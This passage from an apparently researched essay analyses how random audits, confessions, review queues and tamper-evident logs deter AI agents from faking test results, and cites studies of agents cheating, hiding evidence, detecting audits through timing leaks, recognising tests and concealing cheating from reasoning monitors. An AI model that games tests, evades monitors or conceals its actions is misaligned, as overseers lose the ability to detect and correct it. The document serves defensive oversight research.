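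The cases on which checkers disagree also tend to be the hardest. Zhang and colleagues checked each run in their benchmark with a fixed test of the final state and a judgement by the model GPT-4.1, and kept only the runs on which the two agreed. This made the labels more reliable but probably made the test easier than ordinary use.

### A limit with an escape clause

Sometimes the agent starts the audit because it wants to do something that a rule would otherwise forbid. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) studies a principal and an agent who knows better than the principal how much money a project needs, but always wants to spend somewhat more than the principal would. Under a "threshold with an escape clause", the agent can spend freely up to a limit. To exceed it, the agent must request an audit, which reveals the true need. If the need is great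 enough, the agent receives the amount that is best for the principal. An agent who requests an audit without such a need can expect to be punished.

Many governments' deficit limits have escape clauses of this kind for emergencies. A coding agent could similarly be free to spend up to $50 on computing time per task, and have to submit to an audit to spend more.

Halac and Yared prove that this rule is best if audits cost little enough. Auditing everyone is never best, however little audits cost. At higher costs, the principal may do better to audit only medium-sized requests. This takes fewer audits, but the principal has to let agents with the largest needs overspend. It must also commit to spending levels that it would later prefer to change. If it can't commit, the escape clause is the best rule whenever auditing is worthwhile. Halac and Yared assume that audits always reveal the truth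 and that the principal doesn't randomise.

A small disagreement about spending between the principal and an agent is not worth an expensive audit. In one of the paper's examples, needs are spread evenly over a range and losses grow with the square of the error in spending. A short calculation for that case shows that an escape clause beats a plain limit if an audit costs less than the principal loses when one agent spends whatever it likes. That loss is small when the two disagree only slightly.

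A principal with a fixed number of audits may be unable to examine every request above the limit. Brzustowski and Erlanson show that it should then audit larger requests at random, with a probability that rises with the size of the request. An agent that passes the audit receives everything it asked for, and one that lied receives nothing. An unaudited agent may receive less than it requested.

Suppose the limit is $50 and an agent asks for $100. If the chance of an audit is 25%, the principal can give an unaudited agent $66.67. A liar then receives $50 on average (0.75 × $66.67), no more than it could have had honestly. If the chance is 50%, the principal can grant the full $100. An honest agent may therefore benefit from an audit, because it receives the full amount if it passes.

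### Sharp thresholds and truthful reports

An agent's stated confidence can also decide whether someone checks its work. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, studied an agent that knows how likely its proposed action is to succeed and reports a probability to the principal. It loses points for inaccuracy once the outcome is known but gains from approval to act on its own, so it has a reason to overstate its chances.

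In the paper's main example, the principal benefits from approving actions with at least a 40% chance of success. The agent's expected loss from misreporting is the square of the difference between the reported and true probabilities, and approval is worth 0.09 on the same scale. Since 0.3² = 0.09, the agent is willing to overstate its chance of success by up to 30 percentage points. If the principal approved every report of 40% or more, agents with a true chance of 10% would claim 40% and be approved.

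Setting the threshold at 70% solves this. An agent with a 35% chance would have to overstate by 35 points and lose 0.1225, so it tells the truth and the principal turns it down. An agent with a 50% chance overstates by 20 points and loses 0.04, and the principal approves it. The principal approves exactly the agents it should, although every agent with a chance between 40% and 70% reports 70%.

In a May 2026 abstract of the paper, Lovén and Tarkoma made the stronger claim that smooth scoring can't elicit truthful reports from a strategic agent, whereas sharp thresholds preserve calibration, meaning that reports match what the agent believes. The current version drops this contrast. Sharp thresholds lead to correct decisions but not to truthful reports, and a gradual rule can do equally well if it is steep enough. In the example, the probability of approval could rise steadily from 0% for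 a report of 55% to 100% for a report of 70%. A gentler slope would make some decisions worse.

This result seems to conflict with the worry that agents will settle just below a known audit threshold, for which Wang and colleagues found weak evidence. The difference is that in Lovén and Tarkoma's model, an agent loses more by telling a larger lie, so the principal can work out how much agents will lie and set the threshold accordingly. But a coding agent may be able to reword a command so that it scores below the threshold without losing anything. If so, neither a sharp threshold nor a gradual rule separates honest agents from dishonest ones.

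The principal also has to know how much the agent values approval. If approval were worth 0.16 instead of 0.09, agents would overstate their chance of success by up to 40 percentage points, and a 70% threshold would let through actions with only a 30% chance.

### When the agent reports itself

Suppose an agent that has faked a test result can confess before the principal chooses which runs to audit. If it confesses, it receives a reduced penalty, s, and the principal doesn't audit the run.

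| What the agent does | Average result for the agent |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0 |
| Fakes and confesses | g − s |
| Fakes and stays silent | g − p × d × F |

Confessing is at least as good as staying silent if s is no larger than p × d × F. Honest work is at least as good as faking and confessing if s is no smaller than g. Both conditions hold when

g ≤ s ≤ p × d × F.

If s is below g, the agent can fake every result, confess every time and still profit. If s is above p × d × F, the agent does better by staying silent and risking an audit. A suitable s therefore exists only if p × d × F is at least g, which is the original deterrence condition, so the principal must keep auditing silent runs at the same rate as before. In the coding example, an audit rate of 12.5% allows only s = 1, while a rate of 15% allows any s from 1 to 1.2.

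False alarms narrow the range, because an honest agent also expects to lose p × a × F. The smallest workable s becomes g + p × a × F, which is 1.075 units if audits wrongly flag 5% of honest runs and the audit rate is 15%.

Self-reports are useful when some gains are too large for the expected penalty to deter faking. If the gain never varies and the principal deters faking completely, the agent has nothing to confess. With the varying gains used earlier, a 50% audit rate and a penalty of 10 units, the agent fakes in about 18 of every 1,000 runs, and audits find about seven of them. If the principal sets s just below the expected penalty of 4 units, the agent fakes about as often but confesses every time. The principal saves only nine audits, worth $180, but it also learns of 11 fakes it would have missed. If it can correct them in time, it avoids $22,000 of harm.

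A confession can also be incomplete. An agent that faked a test and switched off a safety check in the same run might admit only to the faked test, so that the principal doesn't audit the run. The principal can discourage this by auditing some confessed runs and imposing the full penalty for anything the agent left out.

Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, found a similar arrangement in a model of a long-term relationship between a principal and an agent. The principal inspects periodically, but while the agent reports that it is out of compliance, the principal suspends inspections and fines the agent.

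OpenAI researchers have proposed training models to confess without any such penalty. In a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), they compare confession to an anonymous tip line where a model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep what it earned by misbehaving. In the notation above, s is at most zero. Confessions may then be more honest, but they don't deter the misbehaviour, so something else must deter it.

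In *Spilling the Beans*, Li et al. (2026) tested whether a model can learn to report its own misconduct. They trained GPT-4.1 on short conversations. As Chaurasia, Tan and Li describe the method, the model answers a factual question, lying half the time, and then, when asked, says truthfully whether it lied. They then gave the model tasks with a hidden objective, such as sending the user a particular link, and told it to keep the objective secret. Afterwards, they asked it about hidden objectives.

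The trained model's answers identified hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of reported ones that were real. The trained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objectives. The model without this training lied, scored 0 and revealed no details.

Honesty about simple lies therefore carried over to a different and more serious kind of misconduct. However, the hidden objectives came from written instructions, and *Spilling the Beans* warns that the results may not hold for objectives that a model acquires in training. The models also had little reason to keep the secret beyond being told to, so the experiment is a weak guide to what happens when confessing lowers a model's reward. Chaurasia and colleagues also report that the training led the model to make more factual errors on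 questions like those it had trained on.

An agent can't report a violation it doesn't recognise. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts that raised their scores improperly. When agents took a shortcut, six of the seven showed they were aware of it in at least 88% of cases, according to a language model that read the runs. Kimi K2.5 showed no awareness in 47.1% of its 34 cases. Agents that were aware of a shortcut didn't always question it. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a success in 77.9% of its cases and questioned its validity in 1.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7%. A principal may get more useful reports by asking about specific actions than by asking whether the agent cheated.

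### The queue for human review

Most triggers produce flags, and a person has to decide which flags mark real violations. When AI companies monitor the agents they use internally, further filters may discard some flags before anyone sees them, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*.

Each stage can miss violations. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of them, the filters keep 70% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of the violations that reach them. Only about half of all violations then lead to any response. Anthropic tests its monitor on made-up attacks and publishes the share it flags, but GovAI notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the share that the later filters pass on to a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything its employees flag independently, which proves little if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies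 publish figures for each stage and the delay between an attack and its detection.

When violations are rare, most flagged runs are false positives. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the runs were harmful, so 59 of the 63 runs that the tuned gate flagged were harmful. If 10,000 runs a week contained only ten violations and the flagging rates stayed the same, the gate would flag about seven violations and 589 honest runs, so only about one flag in 80 would be correct.

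If each review takes 15 minutes, two people each working 40 hours a week can complete 320 reviews a week. The table's figures hold if they pick flagged runs at random when they can't review them all.

| Monitor | Flagged runs per week | Hours to review them all | Share of violations reviewed with 320 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits every action | 1,187 | 297 | 22% |
| Tuned gate | 597 | 149 | 39% |
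| Tuned gate, if it flagged only 1% of honest runs | 107 | 27 | 73% |
| No monitor, random reviews | none | | 3.2% |

Even with so many false positives, a review triggered by the tuned gate is about 12 times as likely to reach a violation as one chosen at random. But the monitor that detects the most violations performs worse than the gate, because its extra false positives take up reviewers' time. If the principal can't hire more reviewers, reducing false positives helps more than raising detection. These rates come from a benchmark designed to tempt agents into harm, and ordinary runs may produce fewer false positives.

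Escalating only flagged cases to people also improved detection in an experiment, by 15% at a false-positive rate of 1% (Kale, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*).

Better detection can also create more work without reducing harm. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) considers a regulator that uses AI to detect harmful conduct by a firm. After a penalty, the firm can stop or pay to redesign the conduct so that the regulator has to detect it again. If penalties are limited and the regulator invests too little in monitoring, the firm keeps redesigning, and the regulator handles more cases while total harm stays the same. The firm stops once caught only if the regulator invests above a certain level, which rises if the firm also uses AI to make redesign cheaper. When the people who must review what the AI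 flags have limited time, the false-positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

Clear definitions can remove some false positives before they reach a reviewer. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tested monitors on an agent that matches orders with delivery records. One set of instructions counted only two actions as manipulating the score: removing required orders from the task, and marking an order complete before checking it against its own delivery records. The instructions also listed honest mistakes and stated that a failed task is not by itself evidence of manipulation. A later version required the monitor to list the log entries that showed each action before it gave a score. A human reviewer could also start from that list.

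Some output should go straight to a person without passing through a screening model first. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, point out that the model's false rejections send correct work back to be redone, and its false acceptances use up screening capacity without saving people any work.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, treat human review as a queue and let the risk-score threshold for escalation depend on the backlog and the algorithm's current reliability. Raising the threshold when the queue is long keeps waiting times down, but it also makes review less likely when many agents may be cheating. A principal who relies on penalties should therefore reserve some reviews for runs below the threshold.

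## Keeping random audits unpredictable

Random reviews deter violations only if the agent can't tell beforehand which runs the principal will select. Suppose the coding agent learns the outcome of the draw before it acts in a fraction q of its runs. In those runs it fakes the test result whenever no audit is coming. In the others, an audit rate of 12.5% still deters it. The agent therefore fakes in

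q × (1 − p)

of all runs, and every audited run looks clean. If q is 10%, it fakes in 8.75% of runs. (This is an original example, not a published result.) Over 1,000 runs, the principal pays for 125 audits, finds nothing and suffers about $175,000 of harm. A larger penalty changes nothing, because the agent never pays it. More audits help only slowly: to bring fakes down to 1% of runs, the principal would have to audit 90% of them.

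Some leaks reveal only that an audit is coming. Suppose a warning appears in 10% of audited runs and never in unaudited ones. A run without a warning has an 11.4% chance of an audit, which is slightly too low to deter, so the agent gains by faking in every such run. The principal can restore deterrence by raising the audit rate to 13.7%. If the warning appeared in 90% of audited runs, the rate would have to be about 59%.

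### What random audits measure

Random audits also show how often the agent breaks the rules across all its runs, including those that no targeting rule or risk score would select.

If 1% of runs contained a violation and audits never missed one, 300 random audits would find nothing only about one time in 20. A principal who finds nothing in 300 audits can therefore be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1%. If audits catch only 80% of violations, that upper limit rises to 1.25%. A principal who audits 2% of runs needs 15,000 runs to reach 300 audits.

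A limit of 1.25% may not be very reassuring, because at $2,000 per violation it allows for an average of $25 of harm per run, while auditing every run would cost only $20 per run. Lowering the limit to 0.125% takes 3,000 clean audits, which cost $60,000. At the same audit rate, that many audits would take 150,000 runs, and the developer may replace the model before then.

False alarms make rare violations much harder to measure. If audits wrongly flag 5% of honest runs, they flag 5% of all runs when there are no violations and 5.75% when one run in 100 contains a violation. The principal would need about 5,500 audits to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 95% confidence level, even if it knew the false-alarm probability exactly. Checking each flagged run a second time, more carefully, would usually cost less than running that many audits.

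The same arithmetic limits what a principal can learn about the violations a trigger misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs with ten violations, the tuned gate flagged 597 runs and missed about three violations. If the principal randomly audited 300 of the other 9,403 runs, it would have about an 8% chance of finding any of them. A clean result would show only that the gate had probably missed fewer than about 118 violations.

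### How a leak biases the estimate

These limits assume that the agent behaves the same way whether or not an audit is coming. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, work out how wrong an estimate can be when it doesn't. The standard method divides the number of violations found by the audit rate, so at a rate of 20% each one found counts as five. If the agent violates less often in audited runs, the estimate is too low by

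(1 − p) × (violation rate in unaudited runs − violation rate in audited runs).

The error can be as large as (1 − p) × D, where p is the audit rate and D measures how well the agent can predict, before acting, whether it will be audited. D is 0 if nothing the agent sees depends on the random draw, and 1 if the agent always knows the outcome. If the agent learns the outcome in 10% of runs, D is 0.1, so at an audit rate of 12.5% the error can reach 8.75 percentage points, as in the coding example.

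In one simulation with a 20% audit rate, a scripted agent had access to the outcome of every audit draw. It attempted violations in 79.2% of 500 runs, but the estimated violation rate was zero, with a 95% upper limit of 6.1%.

Auditing more often can lead to the false conclusion sooner. As the audit rate rises, the margin of uncertainty shrinks faster than the error, so the upper limit falls below the true rate after fewer runs. With one real model's measured behaviour, this happened after about 4,900 runs at a 5% audit rate and 1,600 at 20%.

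A principal can't detect the error from the audit results. If it knows only that D is below some maximum, it has to add (1 − p) times that maximum to its upper limit. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method using audit results alone can give a tighter limit.

### When to make the draw

The safest time to draw at random whether to audit a run is after the agent has acted. Zhu and colleagues require that, until the agent's action becomes irreversible, nothing the agent sees depends on the draw. An audit of a finished run meets this requirement automatically. Auditing every eighth run fails it, because the agent can count runs and predict every audit. If the audit probability depends on what happened in the run, the auditor can still make the draw with a key kept secret from the agent.

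The principal can reveal the outcome of each draw afterwards, provided the draws are independent. Some visibility may even be necessary. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models a July 2026 incident in which AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. It notes that agents who watched others attack for days without consequence would come to think detection less likely, so deterrence fades unless agents sometimes see others get caught.

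Waiting has a cost, because an audit can't recall an email that the agent has already sent. For work such as a code change, the principal can hold the finished result until the audit is over. But some checks have to begin earlier, for example when privacy rules forbid storing the data they need, or when a system asks a user for approval. Zhu and colleagues propose three protections for these cases:

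- The audit can run silently, so that the agent sees exactly the same thing with or without it.
- The system can show decoy prompts, with a probability that doesn't depend on the real draw.
- The auditor can make a fresh draw for each action, so that earlier delays or notices reveal nothing about the next one.

Fresh draws measure violations per action, and an agent can lower that rate by adding harmless actions. If every run contains one forbidden action among 50, the rate is 2%. Multiplying the rate by the average number of actions per run corrects for this, but it overstates the share of runs with violations when some runs contain several.

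It is hard to hide an audit from the agent. The researchers built a monitor that checks an agent's actions before they take effect, and added a silent audit to some runs. In 1,000 paired runs, the audit changed no decision or recorded response, but its extra work caused a delay that showed in the timestamps tools returned to the agent.

| What the agent could observe | D, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the full outcome) |
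|---|---|
| Text of the response | at most 0.006 |
| Timestamps | at least 0.99 |
| Timestamps, with delays evened out | about 0.07 (interval 0.002 to 0.14) |
| Timestamps rounded to one second, with delays evened out | at most 0.063 |

The delay also grew with the amount the agent had read, so the agent could influence how much leaked. Runs that share a computer can also leak through its total workload, and fresh draws don't prevent that. These measurements come mainly from a monitor the researchers designed themselves. An audit that did no extra work before the action would not have leaked through timing. A smaller test on another system gave a similar but inconclusive result.

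The evidence that language models exploit such leaks is narrower. Zhu and colleagues gave OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini office tasks containing hostile instructions to do something harmful, such as leak confidential data. One version added an instruction to hold back if the model saw an audit notice. Across 136 tasks on which the model was vulnerable, this attack succeeded 67.6% of the time without a notice and 54.4% with one. Without that instruction, a notice lowered the success rate from 83.1% to 75.7%, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. An instruction to hold back when responses were slow produced a smaller difference that could also be due to chance.

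Even this partial response made an estimate wrong. In a live test of 4,000 runs with an audit rate of 20%, the method's upper limit for the violation rate was 19.0%, but the true rate was 20.5%. With silent audits of the same tasks, the upper limit stayed above the true rate throughout. The researchers chose this analysis after the experiment, and their planned test gave only a second-tier verdict. For now, the main danger is an attacker who tells the agent what to look for, although a more capable agent might work that out without help.

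### When the agent hides the evidence

An agent that can foresee audits can cheat in the runs that won't be audited. Keeping the draw secret addresses this problem, but the agent may still be able to hide evidence, which lowers the detection probability d in any run.

The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden study both problems in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026). According to Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, a provider in their model sets the agent's objective and decides when to inspect. The agent can stay within its authority or exceed it, and can spend effort on hiding what it did. Rare random audits deter every type of agent in the model if three conditions hold: evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent doesn't find out before acting whether it will be audited, and the provider can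 build large enough penalties into the agent's objective. More inspection deters some agents but leads those that still exceed their authority to hide more.

In the coding example, suppose hiding a fake reduces the agent's payoff by 0.3 units and lowers the detection probability from 0.8 to 0.2. With a penalty of 10 and an audit rate of 12.5%, a hidden fake brings 1 − 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.45 units on average, so the agent fakes. To deter it, the principal has to audit 35% of runs or raise the penalty to 28. If hiding removed all the evidence, the agent would gain 0.7 units at any audit rate and any penalty. The agent would then stop faking only if hiding reduced its payoff by at least 1 unit, the full gain from faking.

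Concealment also makes audit results misleading. With the varying gains used earlier, an agent facing a 2% audit rate doesn't hide its fakes. It fakes in 85% of runs, and 68% of audits find a fake. At a 12.5% audit rate, hiding them becomes worthwhile. The agent still fakes in 58% of runs, but only 12% of audits find a fake. A principal who looked only at how often audits find a fake would greatly overestimate the improvement.

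In the model of the Hugging Face incident, too, the prospect of an audit gives agents a reason to attack the record the audit relies on. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* finds danger only when agents expect an audit, can reach the record and think they may escape detection. Records that agents can't alter remove the second condition.

Gans and Holden also discuss making violations less profitable and giving credit for stopping. Market Business News describes their case of a task that the agent can't complete legitimately. If only completion earns a reward, and the worst penalty is losing that reward, the agent may do better by making an unauthorised attempt than by giving up. For example, if completion is worth 1 unit and an attempt has a 20% chance of earning it, a credit of 0.2 units for stopping removes the advantage. Gans and Holden's results are theoretical, and they did not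 test these measures on working systems.

Companies can hide problems from auditors in the same way. *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities* (Wang, de Véricourt and Sun, 2024) gives the example of Volkswagen, which wrote software to evade emissions tests after finding that an engine would fail them. In the paper's model, a problem arises at a random time and only the agent, such as a supplier, knows about it. The agent can report it, fix it quietly, or pay to evade audits. The principal can audit, penalise concealment, and offer to cover part of the repair cost if the agent reports the problem.

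When evasion always works, the best policy runs in cycles:

1. At the start of a cycle, an agent that reports a problem pays a small share of the repair cost. This share rises over time, so the agent has a reason to report early.
2. The share stops rising when it equals the cost of evasion, because an agent asked to pay more would rather hide the problem.
3. The principal then audits after a random time. However long the agent has waited, an audit is equally likely in the next hour.
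4. If the audit finds nothing, the share drops back to its minimum and a new cycle begins.

If a repair costs $1,000 and evasion costs $300, the agent's share never exceeds $300 and the principal pays at least $700. Problems in this model arise by chance, so the policy is better suited to an agent that discovers its own mistake than to one that fakes results for gain.

A fixed audit schedule is best when evasion sometimes fails and costs enough, and the agent couldn't afford the repair alone. The principal should then audit as soon as the agent's share reaches the most it can pay. Advance notice does little harm here because the agent has no good way to use it. When evasion is unreliable but cheap, Wang, de Véricourt and Sun could not find the best policy overall, but the best one in a large class of practical policies again used random audits in cycles. In their calculations, as evasion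 became less effective, the principal audited more often at first and then less often.

### Models that recognise tests

A principal can also test an agent with artificial tasks. An agent that recognises these tests can behave well in them and badly elsewhere, even if it knows nothing about which work will be selected for audit.

Anthropic acknowledges this possibility in its research on finding misbehaviour through simulated scenarios. *Norms at a Price* (2026) describes training meant to reduce scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer didn't intend. The model schemed less, but it had also become better at recognising tests, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. The paper also describes an agent trained against a monitor that read its reasoning. The agent kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

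*Norms at a Price* concludes from such cases that reinforcement learning can't distinguish general compliance from compliance that depends on detection. This matters most when a model can tell where detection is likely. If audited and unaudited runs look identical to the model, it can't comply only when audited, though it might still distinguish training from deployment.

Memory could make this easier for the agent. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that tests confined to one session miss awareness that builds up over several sessions or in stored memory. The *Blindfold* experiments have the same gap, because the model started each run without memory of earlier ones.

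Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says evaluators should not expect to catch even a consistently misaligned model if models often know they are being audited and can hide their aims. It suggests measuring the abilities a model would need to evade an audit, such as noticing the test and knowing what the monitor looks for. That could give some reassurance about weaker models, but a capable model might also hide those abilities. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that a model able to make every distinction its evaluator makes can imitate a less capable model so exactly that no behavioural test can tell them apart. The proof does not show that any current model does this.

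A principal can instead make tests indistinguishable from real work. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* models a principal who uses such tests to decide whether to deploy an agent. A misaligned agent gains nothing from deployment if it always behaves well, but if it misbehaves, it may do so during a test and reveal itself. According to the paper's abstract on Oxford Talks, this screens out misaligned agents and disciplines their behaviour, and adding more tests strengthens both effects.

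These results depend on the agent not recognising the tests, and such tests are hard to build for models that notice small differences from real work. Random audits of finished work avoid this problem because the tasks are real and auditors choose which ones to check only after the agent has acted.

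## How better logs reduce the need for audits

An auditor checking a finished run has only the saved records to work from. If the software saved just the final code and the agent's closing message, the auditor may be unable to tell whether a test passed because the agent fixed the bug or because it changed the test. A fuller log lets the auditor catch more fakes, which raises the detection probability, d, and can shorten the search for them, which lowers the audit cost, c.

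At the lowest audit rate that deters misconduct, the principal spends an average of c × g / (d × F) per run on audits. In the coding example, the gain g is 1 unit and the penalty F is capped at 10.

| Log | d | c | Lowest audit rate that deters | Audit cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.4 | $20 | 25% | $5.00 |
| Fuller | 0.8 | $20 | 12.5% | $2.50 |
| Fuller and easy to search | 0.8 | $10 | 12.5% | $1.25 |
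| Fuller but twice as slow to read | 0.8 | $40 | 12.5% | $5.00 |

The fuller log saves $2.50 per run, or $3.75 if it also halves the cost of an audit. But the principal pays for logging on every run, including those nobody audits. A new log that costs an extra k per run is worth having when

k < (g / F) × (c₀ / d₀ − c₁ / d₁),

where the values marked 0 apply without the new log and those marked 1 apply with it. What matters is the ratio of c to d. A log that doubles the detection probability but takes twice as long to read saves nothing.

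Better logs are worth more when the penalty cap is low. At a cap of 100 units, the fuller, searchable log would save only about $0.38 per run, because audits would be rare anyway. At a cap of 2 units, audits using the sparse log cannot deter faking, because even auditing every run gives an average penalty of only 0.8 units. With the fuller log, auditing 62.5% of runs deters faking at a cost of $6.25 per run and avoids $2,000 of harm.

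The saving is also larger when the gain varies between runs. With the exponential gains used earlier and a cap of 10, the principal does best to audit every run if the log is sparse, and audits and remaining fakes together cost about $57 per run. A fuller, searchable log cuts this to about $10.50. The best audit rate falls only from 100% to 92%, because cheaper audits are worth doing more often.

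### What a log has to contain

To judge a run by the coding agent, an auditor needs the instructions and files the agent received, every tool call with its arguments and result, any permission that covered an action, and the identity of whoever wrote each log entry. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) groups such requirements into five dimensions. The examples in the table apply them to the coding agent.

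| Dimension | What the auditor must establish | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | The log records an edit but not which file changed |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context | The log omits an earlier attempt that a safety check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action broke a rule | The log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | The log names the agent that made the edit but not the one that ordered it |
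| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | The agent can rewrite the log |

One missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many events the log contains. Suppose the coding agent may change test files only with a person's approval. If the log records edits but not approvals, an auditor can't tell permitted edits from forbidden ones. The detection probability for this rule is then zero, unless the auditor penalises every edit, including the approved ones.

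The evidence on existing systems is indirect. Nian and colleagues draw on a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. The researchers argue that a project with such basic security gaps is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the scan did not measure the quality of the logs.

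The evidence on how much these logs slow agents down is more direct. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against a set of rules, and writes a signed record of the call, its output and the decision. In a test of 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and less than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls. For a run with 37 tool calls, the average in the web-search study described earlier, the total delay would be about a third of a second. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which agent made each call, but not the full chain of agents that had delegated the work.

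Auditors can recover some information when logs are lost. One method slightly biases each agent's choice of words as it writes, leaving a statistical pattern that an auditor with the right key can detect. In tests with four to six agents, it matched 82% to 87% of the tokens in a joint text to the agent that wrote them. In a harder test that removed all agent identities, it was right only about 22% to 24% of the time, which is too unreliable to justify a penalty. Rival methods reached at most about 4%. The method also can't show whether an agent broke a rule, or repair a record that someone has altered.

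Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they built the tools behind all three sets of results and have not done a complete audit of any deployed system. The results suggest that keeping detailed records adds little technical overhead, but they don't show how much such records raise d.

### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if no relevant event is missing. Many systems protect integrity with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing even one character produces a different hash, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible. The chain works as follows:

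1. The software writes the first entry and calculates its hash.
2. It copies that hash into the second entry, then calculates a hash of the whole second entry.
3. It repeats this for each new entry, so the latest hash depends on everything before it.
4. It regularly sends the latest hash to someone outside the system, who keeps it as a checkpoint.

If someone later edits the second entry to hide a change to a test file, the entry's hash will no longer match the copy in the third entry. The editor could recalculate every later hash, but the final hash would then differ from the checkpoint. Deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain in the same way. If nobody outside holds a checkpoint, whoever controls the log can rewrite the entire chain unnoticed. Digital signatures also prove who wrote the entries, provided nobody has stolen the signing key.

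A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. If the agent changes a test file through a route that bypasses the log, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment called *Hearsay*, in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

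To check that a log is complete, the principal therefore needs a second record that the agent doesn't write. For the coding agent, the server that stores the project's code could record every change it receives, and the principal could compare that record with the agent's log. A change that appears only in the server's record points to a missing log entry, and one that appears only in the agent's log may never have happened.

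Missing records can lower the audit rate as well as the detection probability. If the principal picks runs to audit at random from the agent's own log, it can't pick a run that the log omits. The principal might believe it audits 12.5% of all runs while the audit rate p is zero for the runs it most needs to check.

In *Audita* (2026), Du and Chen describe a record for groups of agents that lets an auditor detect some omissions from the record itself. Agents sign each message and cite the earlier messages that led to it, and the recorder keeps delivery receipts. If a message cites another that is absent, the auditor can see the gap. This works only if agents influence one another solely through the recorded channel. If two agents communicated through a shared file outside it, the auditor would find no trace of the exchange in the record.

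A log that the agent can neither alter nor bypass also limits concealment. In the earlier example, the agent could give up 0.3 units to lower the detection probability from 0.8 to 0.2, so the principal had to audit 35% of runs. Such a log would bring the audit rate back to 12.5% and save $4.50 per run.

### When the right verdict is "undecidable"

Zhao, who also worked on *Auditable Agents*, extends that paper's analysis from single actions to general claims, such as "a person approves every external email". Before looking at evidence, the auditor has to specify four things: the exact rule and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and how those records will determine the verdict. Auditors must also be able to obtain the records. The claim "our agent is safe" fails this test because it specifies none of the four.

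An auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The records contradict the claim if they show at least one violation. They support it if they cover every relevant action and show that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment before any document leaves the firm. Three systems keep records: the agent, a server that issues approvals, and a mail gateway that every external email passes through.

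- The gateway delivered one email for which the approval server's complete log contains no approval. That contradicts the claim. The agent had logged a confirmation click in its own chat window, but the rule requires an approval from the server.
- For another email, the server's log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. The verdict is undecidable, because the approval may have existed.
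- The gateway shows four emails in one set, while the agent's signed log lists only three. The fourth is also undecidable, because a person may have sent it from the same account.

One violation is enough to contradict a claim, but supporting it takes much more evidence. Suppose an agent sends three approved emails in one case, and in another sends the same three plus an unapproved fourth that it doesn't record. An auditor who has only the agent's log sees identical evidence in both cases, so a verdict of "supported" would be wrong in the second. Zhao uses this argument to prove that support requires three conditions. Independent records must be able to reveal any violating action, they must tie each required approval to the action's details, and the auditor must test completeness separately from integrity.

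Zhao's method leaves sampling aside. A principal who relies on random audits doesn't have to prove that every action complied, but it does have to decide what happens when an audit ends without a verdict. Suppose the coding agent can destroy the evidence of half its fakes. If an undecidable audit brings no penalty, d falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the required audit rate doubles to 25%. If every gap brings the full penalty, destroying evidence no longer helps and a rate of about 13% is enough, assuming that 5% of runs have accidental gaps. But honest agents then lose about 0.07 units per run through no fault of their own. (These figures are an original example.)

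The principal can reduce that unfairness by finding out who caused the gap. In the case of the lost server log, Zhao recommends reporting a record-keeping failure separately from the verdict on the email. Du and Chen's system likewise treats destroyed evidence as uncertainty caused by a named party, so destroying evidence never leads to a clean acquittal.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events, but Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The requirement applies from December 2027 for high-risk uses such as those the Act lists in Annex III, and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A consensus report by AI safety experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 makes auditability one of ten principles for managing agents, and recommends logging tool calls, their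 arguments and results, and the agent's reasoning.

### Reasoning text as evidence

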